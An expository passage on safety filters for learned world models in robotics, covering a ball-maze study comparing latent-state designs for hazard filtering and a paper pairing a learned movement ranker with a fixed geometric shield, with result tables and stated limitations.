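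Suppose the first of three cells contains 50 safe steps and no hazards, the second 30 safe steps and one hazard, and the third 20 safe steps and ten hazards. The overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse the second and third cells, which contain half of all safe steps. Mootz and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that any such filter must refuse at least the share of safe steps given by the overlap, and that refusing exactly the cells with hazards achieves this minimum.

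The result depends on the size of the cells, and a single hazard can contaminate a whole cell. A real filter can also distinguish steps within a cell. The overlap is therefore better for comparing latent states at the same resolution than for predicting how many actions a particular filter will block.

In the experiment, a ball rolls through a U-shaped maze containing a block whose position changes each episode. The ball's position and speed come from sensors, but the block appears only in the camera images. An action counts as a hazard if it makes the ball hit a wall or the block, either immediately or while braking afterwards. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs. The first adds a classifier to a finished world model, as in the Skittles experiment. The second adds the safety labels to the training of the world model, as latent shielding does. The third leaves the world model alone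 and trains a separate encoder only on the safety labels.

All three filters use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold so that a filter accepts at most about 2% of hazards. Mootz and colleagues also built 600 pairs of scenes to test whether each latent state includes the block. The scenes in a pair differ only in where the block is, so the same action is safe in one and a hazard in the other.

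| | Classifier on a finished world model | Labels in world-model training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards accepted, all kinds | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards accepted, caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
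| Episodes ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The trained world model retained almost no information about the block, even though its encoder received the images. An overlap of 96% is hardly better than sorting the steps into cells at random. With 900 cells and 96,000 steps, about one in six of which is a hazard, nearly every cell would contain a hazard by chance.

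The 2% limit doesn't reveal this problem because it applies to the average over all hazards. Most hazards involve walls, which a filter can avoid using the ball's position alone, so the first filter meets the limit while accepting 15% of the hazards that the block causes. A guarantee for the average hazard can therefore hold even when the latent state omits one kind of hazard.

Without any filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The filter with the separate encoder maintained the success rate and prevented most of the collisions. The other two filters allowed fewer wall contacts, perhaps partly because they stopped the ball in more than 60% of episodes.

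These results come from one maze and one world model. That model doesn't reconstruct images, so a Dreamer agent, which does, might have kept information about the block. The 2% limit applies to random actions like those in the recordings, and may not hold for a planner, which chooses different ones. A separate encoder can recover only what the images contain, so it wouldn't help with an obstacle outside the camera's view.

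### A learned predictor beside a fixed shield

A learned model can also help a robot choose among movements while a separate shield with no learned parts determines which are allowed. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), Zhong, Liu and Wang use a world model to rank up to 16 proposed movements by predicting each one's progress on the task and the probability of a collision, of getting stuck and of failing altogether. The shield then checks each proposal against a map of occupied space and the robot's known shape, joint limits and stopping distance. The robot carries out the highest-ranked proposal that passes. If none passes, it stops, and if necessary it backs up, looks for new proposals or calls a person.

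The shield rejects any movement that fails a check, whatever its rank. A wrong prediction may therefore slow the robot down, but it doesn't weaken the rules the shield enforces. Zhong and colleagues explain that a penalty for predicted collisions, however large, wouldn't give the same protection, because a sufficiently wrong prediction could still rank a dangerous movement first.

Separating the ranking from the shield's check also helps with timing. On the robot's own computer, ranking the proposals takes about 590 milliseconds, while the shield's check takes 14 milliseconds. The robot uses the latest available ranking instead of waiting for a new one, so a slow world model delays better choices but not the shield's check.

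Zhong and colleagues, who work for a robotics company, tested the system on simulated manipulation tasks with 600 episodes per configuration.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal, no check | 54% | 18% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% |
| Ranking and shield | 62% | 3% |
| Random proposal and shield | 31% | 7% |

Adding the ranking to the shield raised the success rate by 7 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The 3-point gain from adding the shield to the ranking could easily be due to chance. Adding the shield to the ranking clearly reduced collisions, but the drop from 4% to 3% when the ranking was added to the shield is too small to show that the ranking made the robot safer.

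Although its rules are fixed, the shield also allowed collisions in 3% of episodes when the ranking chose the movements and in 7% when they were chosen at random. A shield with a complete model and a correct map would have prevented all of these collisions, however bad the proposed movements were. Zhong and colleagues guarantee only that every movement passes the shield's checks. They say this guarantee doesn't cover obstacles that the depth sensor misses or people who step in after the check.

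They also report that their world model missed 14% of collisions, compared with 21% for another learned predictor, not the shield. These figures are hard to interpret. The thresholds were supposed to let every predictor find 90% of collisions, so random guessing should miss only about 10%, yet it is listed as missing 88%.

The fixed shield again requires a hand-written model, so it can check only what such a model can describe. An arm that lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end can pass every check on shape, speed and stopping distance while the sweets fall out. In this system, only the learned ranking could place such a lift below other proposals, and the robot still carries it out if no higher-ranked proposal passes the shield.
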